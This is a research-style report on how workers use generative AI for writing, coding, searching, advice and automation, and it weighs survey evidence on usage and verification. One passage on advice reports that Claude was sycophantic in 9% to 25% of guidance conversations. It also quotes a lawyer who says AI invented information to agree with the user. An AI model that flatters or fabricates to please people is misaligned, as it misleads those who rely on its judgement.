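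We know less about ideas than about drafting because few questionnaires cover them. For example, the uses that Kemp reports from Gallup's list don't include brainstorming. DORA, a Google research programme on how software teams work, is an exception. In the questionnaire in its *Survey Questions*, it asks how much people have relied on AI in the past three months for each of a long list of tasks, with separate items for brainstorming and for general proofreading and editing. But the list also has a single item for "creating or editing reports", so it separates ideas from text better than it separates drafting from editing.

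### Code

The largest recent survey of programmers is the *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers. It collected 30,903 responses from 169 countries, although only about 14,400 people answered the questions about attitudes to AI. Respondents reported whether they used AI tools or agents in their role at work, and which kinds. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), the question up to 2025 was about AI in the respondent's "development process". A programmer who uses ChatGPT only for emails would count as a user under the new wording but probably not under the old one, so the 2026 figure isn't strictly comparable with earlier ones.

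Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), a summary by a company that trains programmers, reports that 83% of respondents used at least one AI tool. These were the main tasks:

- generating code in familiar areas (69.3%)
- debugging, troubleshooting or refactoring, which means tidying code without changing what it does (63.8%)
- answering straightforward technical questions (59.4%)
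- writing or improving tests (58.1%)
- understanding a new codebase (49.7%)

Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports slightly lower figures for the first two, 67% and 61%, perhaps because it covers a slightly different group. Only 20% used AI to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live production systems.

The most common use is to generate code of a familiar kind, which the programmer can therefore check. That fits the answers about trust, where 48% said they trusted AI output when they could easily verify it, and only 6.6% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions. The five tasks cover creation, advice and information in the IBM scheme, so someone who says "I use AI for coding" may mean any of them.

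Ardan Labs reports that 46% of the programmers Stack Overflow surveyed didn't use AI for communication tasks and had no plans to, while writing emails was the top use in the public sector.

Stack Overflow's survey may understate heavy AI use. The company recruits respondents mainly through its own website, blog and mailing list, and 64% of them said they now visit the site less for simple questions. The programmers who have switched to AI most completely may therefore never have seen the survey.

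JetBrains, which makes programming software, including AI tools, reports higher figures. In JetBrains Research's *AI Coding Agents* (2026), 90% of professional developers used coding agents at work at least weekly, and 68% used them daily. JetBrains surveyed more than 15,000 developers in eight languages between May and July 2026, set quotas for each region, and weighted the results to correct for having too many of its own customers in the sample. It has a commercial interest in high figures, but its method is more careful than Stack Overflow's.

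### Why only 16% of AI users code with it

Gallup's figure for coding assistance, 16% of AI users, is much lower than these numbers because Gallup's AI users include nurses, shop managers and accountants, most of whom never write a program. If one AI user in ten were a programmer and nine in ten programmers used AI for code, programmers would contribute 9 of the 16 percentage points. The other 7 would come from people in other jobs, like the IBM participant who wanted a script for an Excel spreadsheet.

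Frequent users, 22% of whom use AI for coding, were 30 of every 52 AI users in Gallup's survey, or about 58%. Combining their rate with the 8% for less frequent users gives:

0.58 × 22% + 0.42 × 8% = 12.8% + 3.4% ≈ 16%.

About four in five people who code with AI are therefore frequent users. People who use AI often may branch out into coding, or programmers may tend to use AI often. The second explanation probably accounts for most of the gap, because 68% of the developers JetBrains surveyed used agents every day, while only 15% of US employees used any AI daily in the same period.

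The same problem affects Gallup's comparison of uses. Of employees who use AI for coding, 77% said it had improved their productivity, compared with 68% of those who use it for writing and editing. AI may well help more with coding, since programmers can test the result. But if most people who code with AI are frequent users, they already find it worth using often, and they might rate it highly whatever they used it for.

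### How much the worker contributes

"Writing with AI" can mean having an LLM fix a comma or sending a report that it wrote from a one-line request. Only one of the surveys here measures how much of the work the AI did, and it is about code. In JetBrains Research's *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), developers estimated what percentage of the code they produced for work in the previous month was generated entirely by AI agents, what percentage they wrote with some AI assistance, and what percentage they wrote without any.

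The averages were about 47%, 38% and 27%. They add up to 112% because developers chose ranges, such as 21% to 40%, and JetBrains used the midpoint of each. If we scale them down to 100%, agents wrote about 42% of the code, developers with AI help about 34%, and developers alone about 24%. These averages hide large differences between people, and JetBrains used a statistical method that puts similar answers together to sort developers into three types:

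| Type of developer | Share of developers | Code generated entirely by agents | Code written with AI assistance | Code written without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic coders | 31% | 84% | 15% | 6% |
| AI-assisted coders | 47% | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| Manual coders | 23% | 10% | 25% | 75% |

Developers who code mostly by hand also use AI, so many of them would give the same answer in a yes-or-no survey as developers who write almost no code themselves. AI use also varies with the type of work. Developers who mainly use C or C++, languages common in operating systems and devices, wrote 38% of their code without AI, well above the average. About a quarter of senior developers had agents generate more than 80% of their code, a higher share than among juniors, who leaned more towards AI assistance.

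These are shares of code, not of effort. A developer may spend an afternoon deciding what a program should do, have an agent write it in ten minutes, and spend the next morning reviewing it, yet all of the code counts as generated by the agent. Repetitive tests also count the same as difficult code that took more thought, so 47% probably overstates how much of the job agents do.

For text, the closest equivalent is another study by Abdulhai and colleagues, this time with 100 people recruited through Prolific. Each wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly chose 55 of them to have access to an LLM, which they could use however they liked, and the other 45 had none. The people with access used it in several ways:

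- They asked for ideas and arguments.
- They had it expand on text they had written.
- They wrote a first paragraph and had it finish the essay.
- They asked it to review their essay.
- They had it write the whole thing.

The researchers classed participants as light users if they said the LLM had generated less than 40% of the text and the record of their conversation was consistent with this. The 28 light users included 12 who refused to have the LLM generate any of the essay. The other 27 were heavy users. Light users wrote essays similar to those of people without an LLM, and felt just as strongly that the essays were in their own voice. Heavy users found their essays less creative and much less in their own voice. Their essays were also 69% more likely to take no side than essays by people without an LLM.

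The researchers randomised access to the LLM, but participants chose how much to use it. People with no strong view on money may have been the ones who let the LLM write, which would explain some of the neutral essays. The study is still good evidence that people use the same tool very differently on the same task.

It seems best to treat writing with AI as several activities, which differ in whether the worker supplies the ideas, the wording, both or neither. One objection is that these activities run together, since the same person may ask for an outline, write two pages, have the LLM add a third and then have it polish the whole. Another, which Lee and colleagues raise, is that an unedited draft doesn't prove carelessness, because the worker may have read it closely and decided it was good enough. The share of words a person typed is therefore an imperfect measure of their contribution,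 but it is more informative than Gallup's 51%, which counts someone who uses AI to fix commas the same as someone who sends AI-written reports without reading them.

Asking how well the tool works wouldn't distinguish them either. In the essay study, heavy users were about as satisfied with their essays as people who had written every word, and reported about as much difficulty writing.

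## Information: searching, learning, summarising and analysing

Workers make many requests to LLMs only to find something out, not to produce something they would keep. Brachman and colleagues sort these requests into searching, learning, summarising and analysing. Suppose an official in a transport ministry is preparing advice on whether to charge drivers for entering a city centre. The official might use an LLM to search for the year London introduced its charge, or to learn how these charges work and usually affect traffic. The LLM might also summarise a 90-page evaluation of another city's charge, or analyse a spreadsheet of traffic counts to find out which roads became busier.

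How easily an official can tell whether an LLM's answer is right depends largely on whether the official supplied the source material. Officials who want a summary or analysis give the LLM material they already have, while those who are searching or learning have only a question, and the answer has to come from somewhere else.

### How a worker can check each kind of answer

An official who uses a language model to summarise a 90-page evaluation can check a claim in the summary, such as a 15% fall in traffic, by looking for it in the original. Omissions are harder to spot, because an official who hasn't read the evaluation can't know that the summary leaves out a chapter on bus delays. Checking the whole summary would mean reading all 90 pages, which the official wanted to avoid, so most people probably check only the claims they intend to use.

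An LLM that looks nothing up answers from patterns it learned in training, so there is no source to check the answer against, and a wrong year reads as smoothly as the right one. An official who wants to check the year has to search for it elsewhere. The LLM may still have saved time, because confirming an answer is often easier than finding one. For example, an official who doesn't know what a regulation is called can't easily search for it, but can look it up in seconds once the LLM has suggested a name.

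Learning is riskier because an explanation contains many claims that the learner can't yet judge. Brachman and colleagues point out that experts in a task may be able to evaluate an LLM's output, while workers using it to learn or find information may not.

How hard an analysis is to check depends on how the LLM produced it. If it wrote a formula or a short program, someone can read and rerun it. If it read 200 letters from residents and listed their main concerns, the only real check is to read the letters. One IBM participant in 2024 complained that the same prompt gave different people different responses. This hardly matters for a draft email, but it could lead two officials to different conclusions from the same letters.

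### What web search and longer inputs changed

Two improvements have made some of these checks easier. The first is web search, which lets an LLM write a query, read some of the pages it finds, and answer from them with links. The worker can then compare the answer with a source, as with a summary. Brachman and colleagues expect such systems, for example Perplexity, to make searching and learning easier to verify.

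A worker has to open a linked source to check an LLM's answer against it. *Google users are less likely to click on links* (Lieb, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center analysis of how people used Google in March 2025. Those who saw an AI summary were less likely to click through to other websites than those who didn't. Carelessness may explain some of this, but Google may also show summaries more often for simple questions, which people can settle without opening a page. If people seldom open the sources, though, links do less for accuracy than they seem to. The page may also be out of date, or the LLM may have misread it.

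The second improvement is that LLMs can process much longer texts. In 2023 an IBM participant said that length limits made it hard to summarise or analyse large documents. A worker could summarise a report in parts, but would then miss a contradiction between chapters 2 and 9. Longer limits also help with searching, because the official can upload the whole evaluation, ask which months it covers, and check the answer on the relevant page.

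IBM employees wanted to do the same with their company's internal information. One hoped to load all the team's source code and the company's policies into an LLM and question it "when other developers are gone for the day or have left the company". Another wanted a bot that could answer colleagues' common questions from an internal group's documents. Many companies still seem unable to offer this. Glean, which sells workplace search software and so benefits from the finding, reports that 53% of workers say their AI systems can't reach critical information they need for their jobs.

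### The Kubernetes lesson

An IBM participant in the 2023 survey gave the most detailed account of learning from an LLM. When the participant heard that their team was about to start working with Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers, they immediately began asking ChatGPT about it. ChatGPT summarised the subject well and took into account that the participant could program and had some experience of cloud computing, so the explanations were "neither too condescending, nor too over my head".

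The same participant found that ChatGPT had much less information about REST APIs, a common way for programs to exchange data over the web. It even gave examples from the wrong API.

Such an example can look correct because its commands may be real ones from another product, but a programmer who runs it will usually get an error within minutes. A wrong explanation of when to use Kubernetes produces no error message, and the team might not notice the mistake until it had built a system that didn't suit its needs. The participant could therefore test the examples but could judge the explanations mainly by how clear they were, so the complaint is stronger evidence than the praise. However, the participant already knew something about cloud computing and would probably have noticed a major mistake.

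The story also shows a limit in how many people test LLMs. The same survey found that employees who were only trying them out often asked questions they could already answer. This is a sensible start, but it may reveal little about the unfamiliar subjects where a worker needs help, since ChatGPT was good on one technical subject and poor on a neighbouring one. Current models know far more than ChatGPT did in 2023 and can look up a product's documentation, so this particular mistake is less likely now, but a learner would still find it hard to notice the mistakes that remain.

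### What "search or research" can mean

In Gallup's survey for the second quarter of 2026, 49% of AI users ticked "search or research". A lawyer who looks up a filing deadline could tick this item, and so could a consultant who has an agent compile a market study or a biologist who uses an LLM throughout a research project. These people rely on the LLM to very different degrees, which the 49% figure doesn't show.

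Summarising isn't a separate item among the uses that Kemp reports from that survey. Someone who has an LLM condense long email threads might tick "search or research", the item for managing information, the item for managing email, or none of them. In describing its results for the first quarter of 2026, however, Gallup named summarising information as one of the activities that many employees say AI helps them do more efficiently.

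Gallup's list was different a year earlier, when 42% of AI users said they used AI to consolidate information, 41% to generate ideas and 36% to learn new things (HR Grapevine, 2025). "Consolidating" presumably includes summarising, but it also suggests combining several sources. One IBM participant in 2024 chose "other" and wrote in "consolidating information", although summarising was on the list, so at least one person distinguished the two. Because the items changed, we can't tell from Gallup's figures whether more AI users were looking for information in 2026 than in 2025.

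Search engines cause a further problem because they now contain generative AI, such as the AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, in Google's search results. Southern (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High*, reports that 60% of US adults read AI Overviews and 49% use chatbots, so at least 11% read AI Overviews without using a chatbot. An accountant who googles a tax threshold and reads the summary has used generative AI to find information at work, but may not think of it that way when a pollster asks.

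In a 2025 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 60% of Americans said they used AI to find information at least some of the time, but only about 40% had used it for work tasks or for coming up with ideas, Newsday reported. The gap may be partly because some of the 60% had search engines in mind. The question about finding information also wasn't limited to work, so others may have used a chatbot only at home, for recipes or medical questions.

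### Where workers say it helps

Kemp reports that 65% of employees who use AI for search or research say it has improved their productivity, the lowest figure he gives for any use. The figure for data science or analytics is 75%.

Analysis may get higher ratings than search because of who chose each item, as with the ratings for coding, rather than because AI is better at analysis. Among employees who use AI for one or two purposes, 45% report better productivity, compared with 90% of those who use it for seven or more. People who use AI for very little else are likely to use it for search, whereas those who analyse data with it probably also write and code with it, and would rate it highly anyway. The type of saving may matter too, since an hour less on a spreadsheet is easier to notice than twenty searches that were each a minute shorter.

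Workers' own descriptions are more informative about what goes wrong. Jill Walker Rettberg, a professor of digital culture at the University of Bergen, gave a talk to public sector knowledge workers who write reports summarising research, coordinate funding schemes and advise on policy. She asked them to type in what they had found LLMs useful for and what hadn't worked. The table sorts their answers by the IBM activities.

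| Activity | Useful | Didn't work |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | – | Literature searches, finding factual information |
| Summarising | Long texts | Large or complex documents |
| Analysing | Structuring information, comparing data | Comparing data, analysing texts or complex topics, Excel |
| Other | Translation, copy-editing | Making a seating chart, keeping several perspectives in a text, specialised subjects that few people discuss online |

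These workers list search only among the failures, although it is one of the most common uses in national surveys. One reason may be that they need more reliable results. A literature search for a policy report has to find the important studies without inventing any, whereas a rough answer is good enough for many everyday questions. These workers also know their subjects well enough to notice an invented reference. A less expert group might have missed such mistakes and listed search as a success.

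Summarising appears in both columns, and the answers suggest complexity is the problem. A long text can be cut heavily and still make sense if it has one argument, but a summary of two competing arguments may leave one out, which fits the complaint about keeping several perspectives. In the IBM survey a year after the first, one participant wanted summaries of "more complex items including architecture, proposals", which suggests the available tools weren't managing them.

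Rettberg's lists come from one audience and don't include counts, so any entry may have come from just one person. The post also mentions a test in which LLMs failed at 70% of office tasks, so the audience was probably describing models much weaker than those of late 2026. The lists are useful for knowing which problems to look for, though some, such as those with Excel, may well have eased since.

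### Researchers in 2024

Published researchers answered differently about search. *LLMs as Research Tools* (Liao, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) surveyed people who had written at least one paper listed on Semantic Scholar, a free research database. The survey received 1,226 responses, of which 816 remained after incomplete or poor ones were removed. The questionnaire divided LLM use into six kinds: information seeking, editing, ideas and framing, writing text directly, cleaning and analysing data, and generating data.

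Of these researchers, 81% had used LLMs in their research. They reported information seeking and editing most often, and analysing and generating data least often. Junior researchers, non-White researchers and those whose first language isn't English used LLMs more than others. Participation was voluntary, so the share among all researchers may be lower than 81%.

Information seeking was among the most common uses for the researchers Liao and colleagues surveyed, while Rettberg's audience listed literature searches as a failure. These findings are compatible, because a researcher can use an LLM every day to explain an unfamiliar method and still not trust it to list the papers on a topic. False information was among the risks that Liao and colleagues' participants mentioned most.

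The survey is now mainly of historical interest because it predates two years of rapid improvement in the models, especially at data analysis. But its ranking of uses has held up better. Among US employees who use AI, search and editing were still far more common than data analysis in 2026. This doesn't mean that people who analyse data avoid AI, because many jobs involve no data analysis.

### Less time spent searching

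In November 2026, Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reported that frequent users say they have spent less time searching and writing since they began using AI at work. Most report no change in collaboration or mental effort. Searching and writing are also the activities for which employees most often use AI, so one would expect them to take less time if the tools work.

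There are three reasons for caution. Only about a third of employees are frequent users, and people who found that AI didn't save them time probably use it less now, so we can't assume that the other two thirds would save time if they used it more. Frequent users have to remember how long they spent searching before they had AI, which for some was three years ago and in a different job. They also may not count time spent with a chatbot as searching. Someone who used to spend half an hour on Google and now spends 20 minutes questioning Claude might report a saving of 10 minutes or of 30.

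It is more surprising that workers reported no change in mental effort. One explanation is that searching takes time but little thought, and the hard part is deciding what to make of the results, which workers still do themselves. Another is that the effort they save on searching goes into checking. Rettberg's advice to the audience raises a different concern, that making material easier to work through can remove some of the thinking. If so, unchanged effort would be good news, but people may be bad at noticing when they have thought less.

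Time savings also vary a lot from person to person. In the Northeastern University survey, Lazer and colleagues found that a third of US workers, or about three in four of those who use AI at least monthly, say it saves them an hour or more a week. The 9% of workers who report saving eight hours or more account for over half of all the hours saved. These figures cover every use of AI, so they don't show how much of the saving comes from searching.

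### Search engines and colleagues

Searching with an LLM could replace a search engine, a colleague or neither. One participant in the IBM surveys asked an LLM about security topics "instead of googling them", but the surveys are less clear about how common this was. Most work users in 2023 had previously done their task by hand, though someone who used to google a question and read the results could have described that as working by hand or using another tool. Few had previously had help from other people, so LLMs seldom seemed to replace colleagues at that time.

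More recent surveys suggest that this has changed. FM magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers* reports that 74% of employees who regularly use AI now ask a chatbot questions they would once have asked a colleague. The figure comes from a global survey by MyIQ, which sells intelligence tests and cognitive training. In a survey for CNBC, SurveyMonkey (2026) found that a quarter of workers who use AI have told a colleague to ask AI before coming to them. HR Reporter's *Why ask a colleague when you can ask Claude?* describes a survey in which 28% of Australian employees said that not wanting to bother a colleague was a reason they used AI.

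However, most of the frequent AI users Gallup surveyed reported no change in collaboration. Meadowlands Media's *Survey* describes a Gensler study of more than 16,400 office workers in 16 countries, which classed 30% of them as AI "power users" and concluded that AI wasn't replacing their contact with other people. Gensler designs offices, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. A worker who takes two questions in ten to a chatbot and the other eight to colleagues would count towards MyIQ's 74%. Few people would call it collaboration to ask a colleague how to write a spreadsheet formula, so employees could ask fewer of these small questions while spending just as long in meetings and on joint projects. FM magazine's concern is about losing the small questions, because informal exchanges help people learn and get to know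 each other.

How far an LLM can replace a colleague as a source of answers probably depends on where the answers are recorded. Any good LLM can explain a spreadsheet formula because the explanation is public, but it can explain why the company dropped a supplier last year only if someone wrote down the reason and the LLM has access to the document. The IBM developer who wanted to question the source code was hoping for this kind of access. Judging by Glean's 53%, many workers still have to ask a person.

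## Advice: guidance, checking and problem-solving

Workers also ask colleagues what to do or whether a piece of work is good enough. When they ask an LLM instead, the request counts as advice because they get a judgement, which they then act on or ignore. The IBM scheme also classes improving an existing text as advice, but workers ask for a judgement outright only when they seek guidance or validation.

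A procurement officer comparing offers from two laptop suppliers might ask an LLM several kinds of question. "How long a warranty does the law require?" is a request for a fact, and the answer is the same whoever asks. "Does this contract cover everything on our checklist?" is a request for validation, and it has a right answer given the officer's checklist. "Which supplier should we choose?" is a request for guidance, and the answer depends on how much the officer cares about price, repair times and the trouble of switching. If the officer hasn't mentioned these priorities, the LLM has to assume some.

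Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by the company that makes Claude, makes the same distinction between guidance and facts. The researchers counted a conversation as guidance only if people asked what they specifically should do, as in "Should I…?", and excluded requests for objective information or for opinions in general terms.

### What workers ask for

Most of the advice workers describe is about code. In IBM's 2023 survey, several people who used LLMs for work had asked them for guidance or validation when software went wrong. A year later, one participant used a tool to verify that a function "does what it is supposed to", and said it caught some problems faster but left most of the legwork to the programmer. Debugging was part of the second most common use in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey. TechInformed reports that in OpenAI's study of company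 accounts, engineers and technical staff were especially likely to use ChatGPT for debugging.

Programmers can test advice more quickly than most other workers because they only have to run the code. A manager who follows an LLM's advice on reorganising a team may wait a year for the result and still not know whether another plan would have gone better.

Omissions are as hard to spot when an LLM checks a document as when it summarizes one. If the LLM flags clause 7 of a contract as missing, the officer can look for that clause, but if it flags nothing, the officer would have to go through the whole checklist to confirm the result. People are also most likely to act immediately when nothing is flagged.

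Workers outside programming ask for guidance too. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, a concert director asked generative AI to suggest pieces to perform and found the suggestions "very American-centric". A woman who works with people with learning disabilities had to consider whether the AI's answers would work in social care, where many organisations lack the budget or equipment. Both could judge the suggestions because they knew things about their situation that the AI lacked.

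### Why people ask for more advice at home

In IBM's 2023 survey, people who used LLMs for work rarely asked for guidance or validation. Those who used them only outside work asked for personal advice much more often, including help with diagnosing a respiratory infection, bringing up children and buying a house. This surprised Brachman and colleagues, given the privacy concerns and the known risks of wrong answers.

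These were different people from the work users, who answered only about work, so the survey can't show that the same person asks for different advice at work and outside it.

Usage data from Claude point the same way, though. Anthropic (2026), in an economic report on how people use its products, finds that 11% of conversations in its chat and office products mainly produce guidance, and that more than 80% of those are personal. Guidance for work is then at most:

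0.11 × 0.20 = 0.022, or about 2% of these conversations.

The true share may be a little higher, because the boundary between work and personal life isn't clear. Professional and career questions made up 26% of the conversations in the guidance study, which was about people's personal lives. An employee who asks whether to accept a promotion is asking about work, but for their own benefit rather than their employer's.

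There are several possible reasons for the difference, and the evidence for them is uneven.

- **Expertise.** People know their own jobs better than they know medicine or property law, so they need less advice at work. Among IBM's personal users, 15% had never done the task before using an LLM for it, compared with 8% of work users. This fits, but it is a difference of roughly nine people against four.
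- **Access to other people.** Employees usually have colleagues to ask. The guidance study found people who told Claude they were using AI precisely because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. This is direct evidence for personal advice, though the researchers don't report how common it was.
- **Privacy and company rules.** Nobody tested whether the company's limits on some LLMs reduced requests for advice. People who type in their own symptoms evidently accept some risk to their privacy. Employees may be more careful with their employer's information, because they could be disciplined for sharing it.
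- **Missing context.** Good advice on a work decision often depends on internal documents that the LLM can't see. IBM participants hoped for future guidance and validation based on their own data, which suggests that they felt this lack.

The last reason seems the most likely to weaken over time, since companies are connecting LLMs to their documents. If it does, work advice could become much more common without any change in what workers want.

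LLMs also tend to agree with the person asking, which matters more for advice than for facts. The guidance study found that Claude was sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree or praise, in 9% of guidance conversations and 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when people pushed back on its answer and 9% when they didn't. Anthropic trained later models to be less sycophantic, and the rate on relationship questions halved between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 in a test built from earlier failures. The problem also arises in professional work. A lawyer in the survey by Lee and colleagues found that AI made up information "to agree with whatever points you are trying to make".

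### Gallup's "general assistance or problem-solving"

The option closest to advice in Gallup's survey is "general assistance or problem-solving", which 39% of AI users chose in the second quarter of 2026. Kemp doesn't break this category down. A manager asking whether to extend a deadline could choose it, and so could a receptionist asking for help with a printer. The word "general" also makes it a natural choice for anyone whose use fits nowhere else on the list.

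The 39% may also leave out some people who get advice from AI. Someone who uses AI to find a bug would probably choose coding assistance, and someone who asks for comments on a report might choose writing and editing. The share of AI users who get advice could therefore be well above or well below 39%. Surveys could settle much of this by asking separately whether people have asked AI what to do about a decision at work and whether they have had it check work against requirements.

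Records of messages don't resolve the matter, because researchers classify them differently. According to the Harvard Gazette (2025), "making decisions and solving problems" was among the top categories of work messages to ChatGPT in nearly every occupation, which sounds far from the 2% for Claude. The ChatGPT researchers matched messages to a US government list of work activities, so a request to fix a spreadsheet formula could count as solving a problem even if the worker wants only the formula. Anthropic labels conversations by what they produced, so the same request would probably count as a formula or a piece of code.

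The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard reports that 56% of work messages were "doing" under OpenAI's division into asking and doing. The remaining 44% is a rough upper limit on advice, because it must cover guidance and most validation as well as every factual question.

### Confidence and critical thinking

Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers, all of whom used generative AI at work at least once a week, about how carefully they consider an AI's judgement before acting on it. Lee and colleagues used the IBM study's categories, except automation, and asked each participant for one example of creation, one of information and one of advice. Participants without an example of one kind could give a second example of another.

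The survey yielded 374 examples of creation, 303 of information and 259 of advice. The 28% share for advice does not measure how often people ask for it, because the researchers requested equal numbers of each type. But with only 259 from 319 people, at least 60 participants gave no usable advice example, so even among weekly users, many may not have had one to give.

Participants reported doing some critical thinking in 59% of the examples. For each one, they also rated from 1 to 5 their confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, in their own ability to do it without AI, and in their ability to evaluate the AI's output. The researchers estimated how each rating related to the odds of critical thinking (the chance that it happened divided by the chance that it didn't).

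| Confidence in | Coefficient | Change in the odds for one extra point |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's ability to do the task | −0.69 | Halved |
| One's own ability to do the task | 0.26 | 30% higher |
| One's ability to evaluate the output | 0.31 | 36% higher |

The last column is *e* raised to the power of the coefficient, so the first row is *e*^(−0.69) ≈ 0.50. Someone with a 60% chance of thinking critically has odds of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. With one more point of confidence in the AI, those odds halve to 0.75, or a chance of about 43%. The finding about confidence in the AI is statistically strong, but the other two only just pass the usual significance test, so they are less certain.

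The study can't show that confidence in AI makes people think less, because an easy task, such as making a paragraph sound more professional, gives a worker good reason both to trust the AI and not to think very hard. Some participants also had little choice, such as a sales representative with a daily quota who used AI to save time and had no room to "ponder over the result".

Participants also compared the effort of six mental activities with and without AI. They reported less effort with AI in most examples of each activity, from 79% for understanding and organising ideas to 55% for evaluation. Evaluation took more effort with AI in about one in six examples, compared with one in 27 for recalling facts. AI seems to reduce the effort of checking least.

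These findings all rely on what people reported about their own thinking on one occasion. Lee and colleagues noticed that some participants confused using the tool with less effort with thinking critically with less effort, especially when they were satisfied with the answer. The participants were also young, with 72% under 35.

### What later studies add

Nobody seems to have repeated the survey with the same workers over time. The closest follow-up, *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026), surveyed 891 college students in the United States and Türkiye using a similar yes-or-no question. Students' confidence in working with AI was linked to reported critical thinking only through experience, and experience only through the habits of dividing up the work with the tool and reworking its output. This doesn't contradict Lee and colleagues, because the students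 rated their confidence in the partnership as a whole, not in the AI alone. It is also another single survey based on self-reports.

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) criticises earlier surveys, including the one by Lee and colleagues, for relying on self-perception. The researchers instead gave people documents of varying relevance and trustworthiness and scored how well they reasoned through a civic decision. This measures thinking better, but they designed the exercise so that it would depend little on background knowledge, which workers rely on for many real decisions.

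Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence in *When AI performs, what remains?* and found that studies mostly follow people for minutes to weeks. One exception is a three-month experiment with 133 patent lawyers. AI improved junior lawyers' drafts more than senior lawyers' drafts, but on a later task without AI, the juniors showed no average gain and the benefit was concentrated among the seniors.

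That experiment was about drafting, and the closest evidence on advice in the review is medical. After doctors began routinely using software that points out possible growths during colonoscopies, their detection rate without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The software is somewhat like validation because it checks what the doctor is looking at, but it isn't a language model. The study was also observational, so something else may have caused the fall.

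### Does advice hand over more judgement than a draft?

Workers who ask an LLM what to do haven't decided yet and may adopt its answer, whereas those who have it draft an email already know what the email is for and can check the draft against that purpose. People also tend to ask for advice on subjects they know little about, where they are least able to spot a bad answer.

A manager might paste a year of notes about an employee into an LLM and have it write the annual review. The notes mention two successful projects and several missed deadlines, and the draft concludes that the employee is "not yet ready for promotion". The manager changes a few phrases and submits it. In the IBM scheme this is creation, and the manager never asked for an opinion, but the LLM's draft determined how much the missed deadlines counted. Another manager asks the LLM for advice on whether the same employee is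 ready for promotion, disagrees with the answer, and writes a favourable review based on their own judgement.

Even if the first manager read the conclusion and agreed with it, it is easier to agree with a written judgement than to form one, and a first draft can influence what follows. Akgun and Toker describe an experiment in which writers who received story ideas from AI produced stories closer to the AI's suggestions.

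The other evidence doesn't support the simple argument either. Lee and colleagues found no significant difference in critical thinking between advice and creation. Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself in each conversation, on a scale from 1 to 5. Ratings were lowest for calculations, translations and plain questions and answers, and high for building websites or presentations, which leave many choices open. These ratings are only a partial test of the argument, because most plain questions aren't requests for guidance and many of the choices in a presentation concern layout.

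How much judgement a worker hands over seems to depend less on the type of request than on what the worker has already decided. The first manager could have kept the decision by telling the LLM which rating to justify. The argument about advice is stronger when the worker knows too little to decide beforehand, but workers can lack that knowledge when they ask for drafts too. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, some participants who accepted AI output by default did so because they doubted their own ability, for example to write a legal letter.

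Most workers would probably say that they should make the final decision. *The Illusion of Relief* (2026) surveyed 44 people in software organisations. Of these, 89% agreed that humans should remain in control of final decisions, but only 52% said that experts reviewed each AI output individually. A decision that nobody has labelled as one can easily get through with the rest of a draft.

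## Automation: handing over a task

A manager who submits an AI-written review without reading it has handed over the whole task, but is unlikely to call this automation in a survey. Researchers use the word in at least three ways, and each covers a different group of workers.

Brachman and colleagues define automation as completing a task in software with little or no human effort. Gallup lets respondents decide what counts as automation when they choose the survey option "automation or process automation".

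Anthropic calls a conversation automated when the user delegates a task to Claude with little or no further input, and augmented when the two collaborate on it. By this definition, someone who pastes in a letter and types "translate this document" has automated the translation, even if they then read the result closely and copy it into an email by hand.

### A weekly sales report

Suppose a sales manager has to send a one-page report every Monday comparing last week's orders with those of the week before. The table shows four ways to do this with AI and how each scheme would probably classify them.

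| What the manager does | IBM | Gallup | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pastes the figures into a chatbot, has it write the report and emails the result | Creation (artifact) | Writing and editing, perhaps data analytics | Automation |
| Pastes in the figures and works out with the chatbot, over several rounds, what the report should stress | Creation (artifact), perhaps advice | Writing and editing, perhaps problem-solving | Augmentation |
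| Has a chatbot write a script that builds and sends the report every Monday | Creation (artifact) | Automation, perhaps coding assistance | Automation, for the conversation about the script |
| Has an agent fetch the figures, write the report and send it every Monday | Automation | Automation | Automation |

Only the scheduled agent counts as automation in all three schemes. In 2024, one IBM participant wanted a very similar tool that would email reports or upload them to a shared folder "regularly on a schedule".

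The script is the hardest case to measure, because the chatbot writes it once and it then runs every Monday without AI. Anthropic's records would contain the conversation in which the manager asked for the script, but nothing from the 50 Mondays that follow. Conversation records can therefore miss automation that works well.

Automation is also hard to distinguish from augmentation. If the manager reads the chatbot's draft and types "make it shorter", Anthropic would probably still count this as automation, because the manager is only giving feedback on work that Claude does.

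### Who reports automating

Gallup's figure for automation in the second quarter of 2026, 16% of AI users, combines 21% of frequent users with 8% of the rest. Kemp reports almost the same gap for managing tasks, schedules or projects, at 21% and 9%. As frequent users were about 58% of AI users, the overall share for this item was about:

0.58 × 21% + 0.42 × 9% = 12.2% + 3.8% ≈ 16%.

The two items overlap in meaning. Scheduling a meeting is a typical example of automation in the IBM scheme, but a Gallup respondent who has AI do it would more likely tick the item for schedules. The share of AI users who ticked at least one of the items is between 16%, if the same people ticked both, and 32%, if nobody ticked both. That share would still be a poor measure of automation in IBM's sense, because someone who only asks a chatbot to draft a project plan could tick the item for projects.

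It isn't clear why frequent users automate more. They may have learned which tasks they can safely hand over, but people who set up a process that runs every day may also start counting themselves as daily users. Among people who reported using AI for automation, 77% said AI had improved their productivity, the same share as among those who used it for coding and higher than for the other uses Kemp reports. However, the question was about AI in general, and people whose attempts at automation failed have probably stopped reporting that use.

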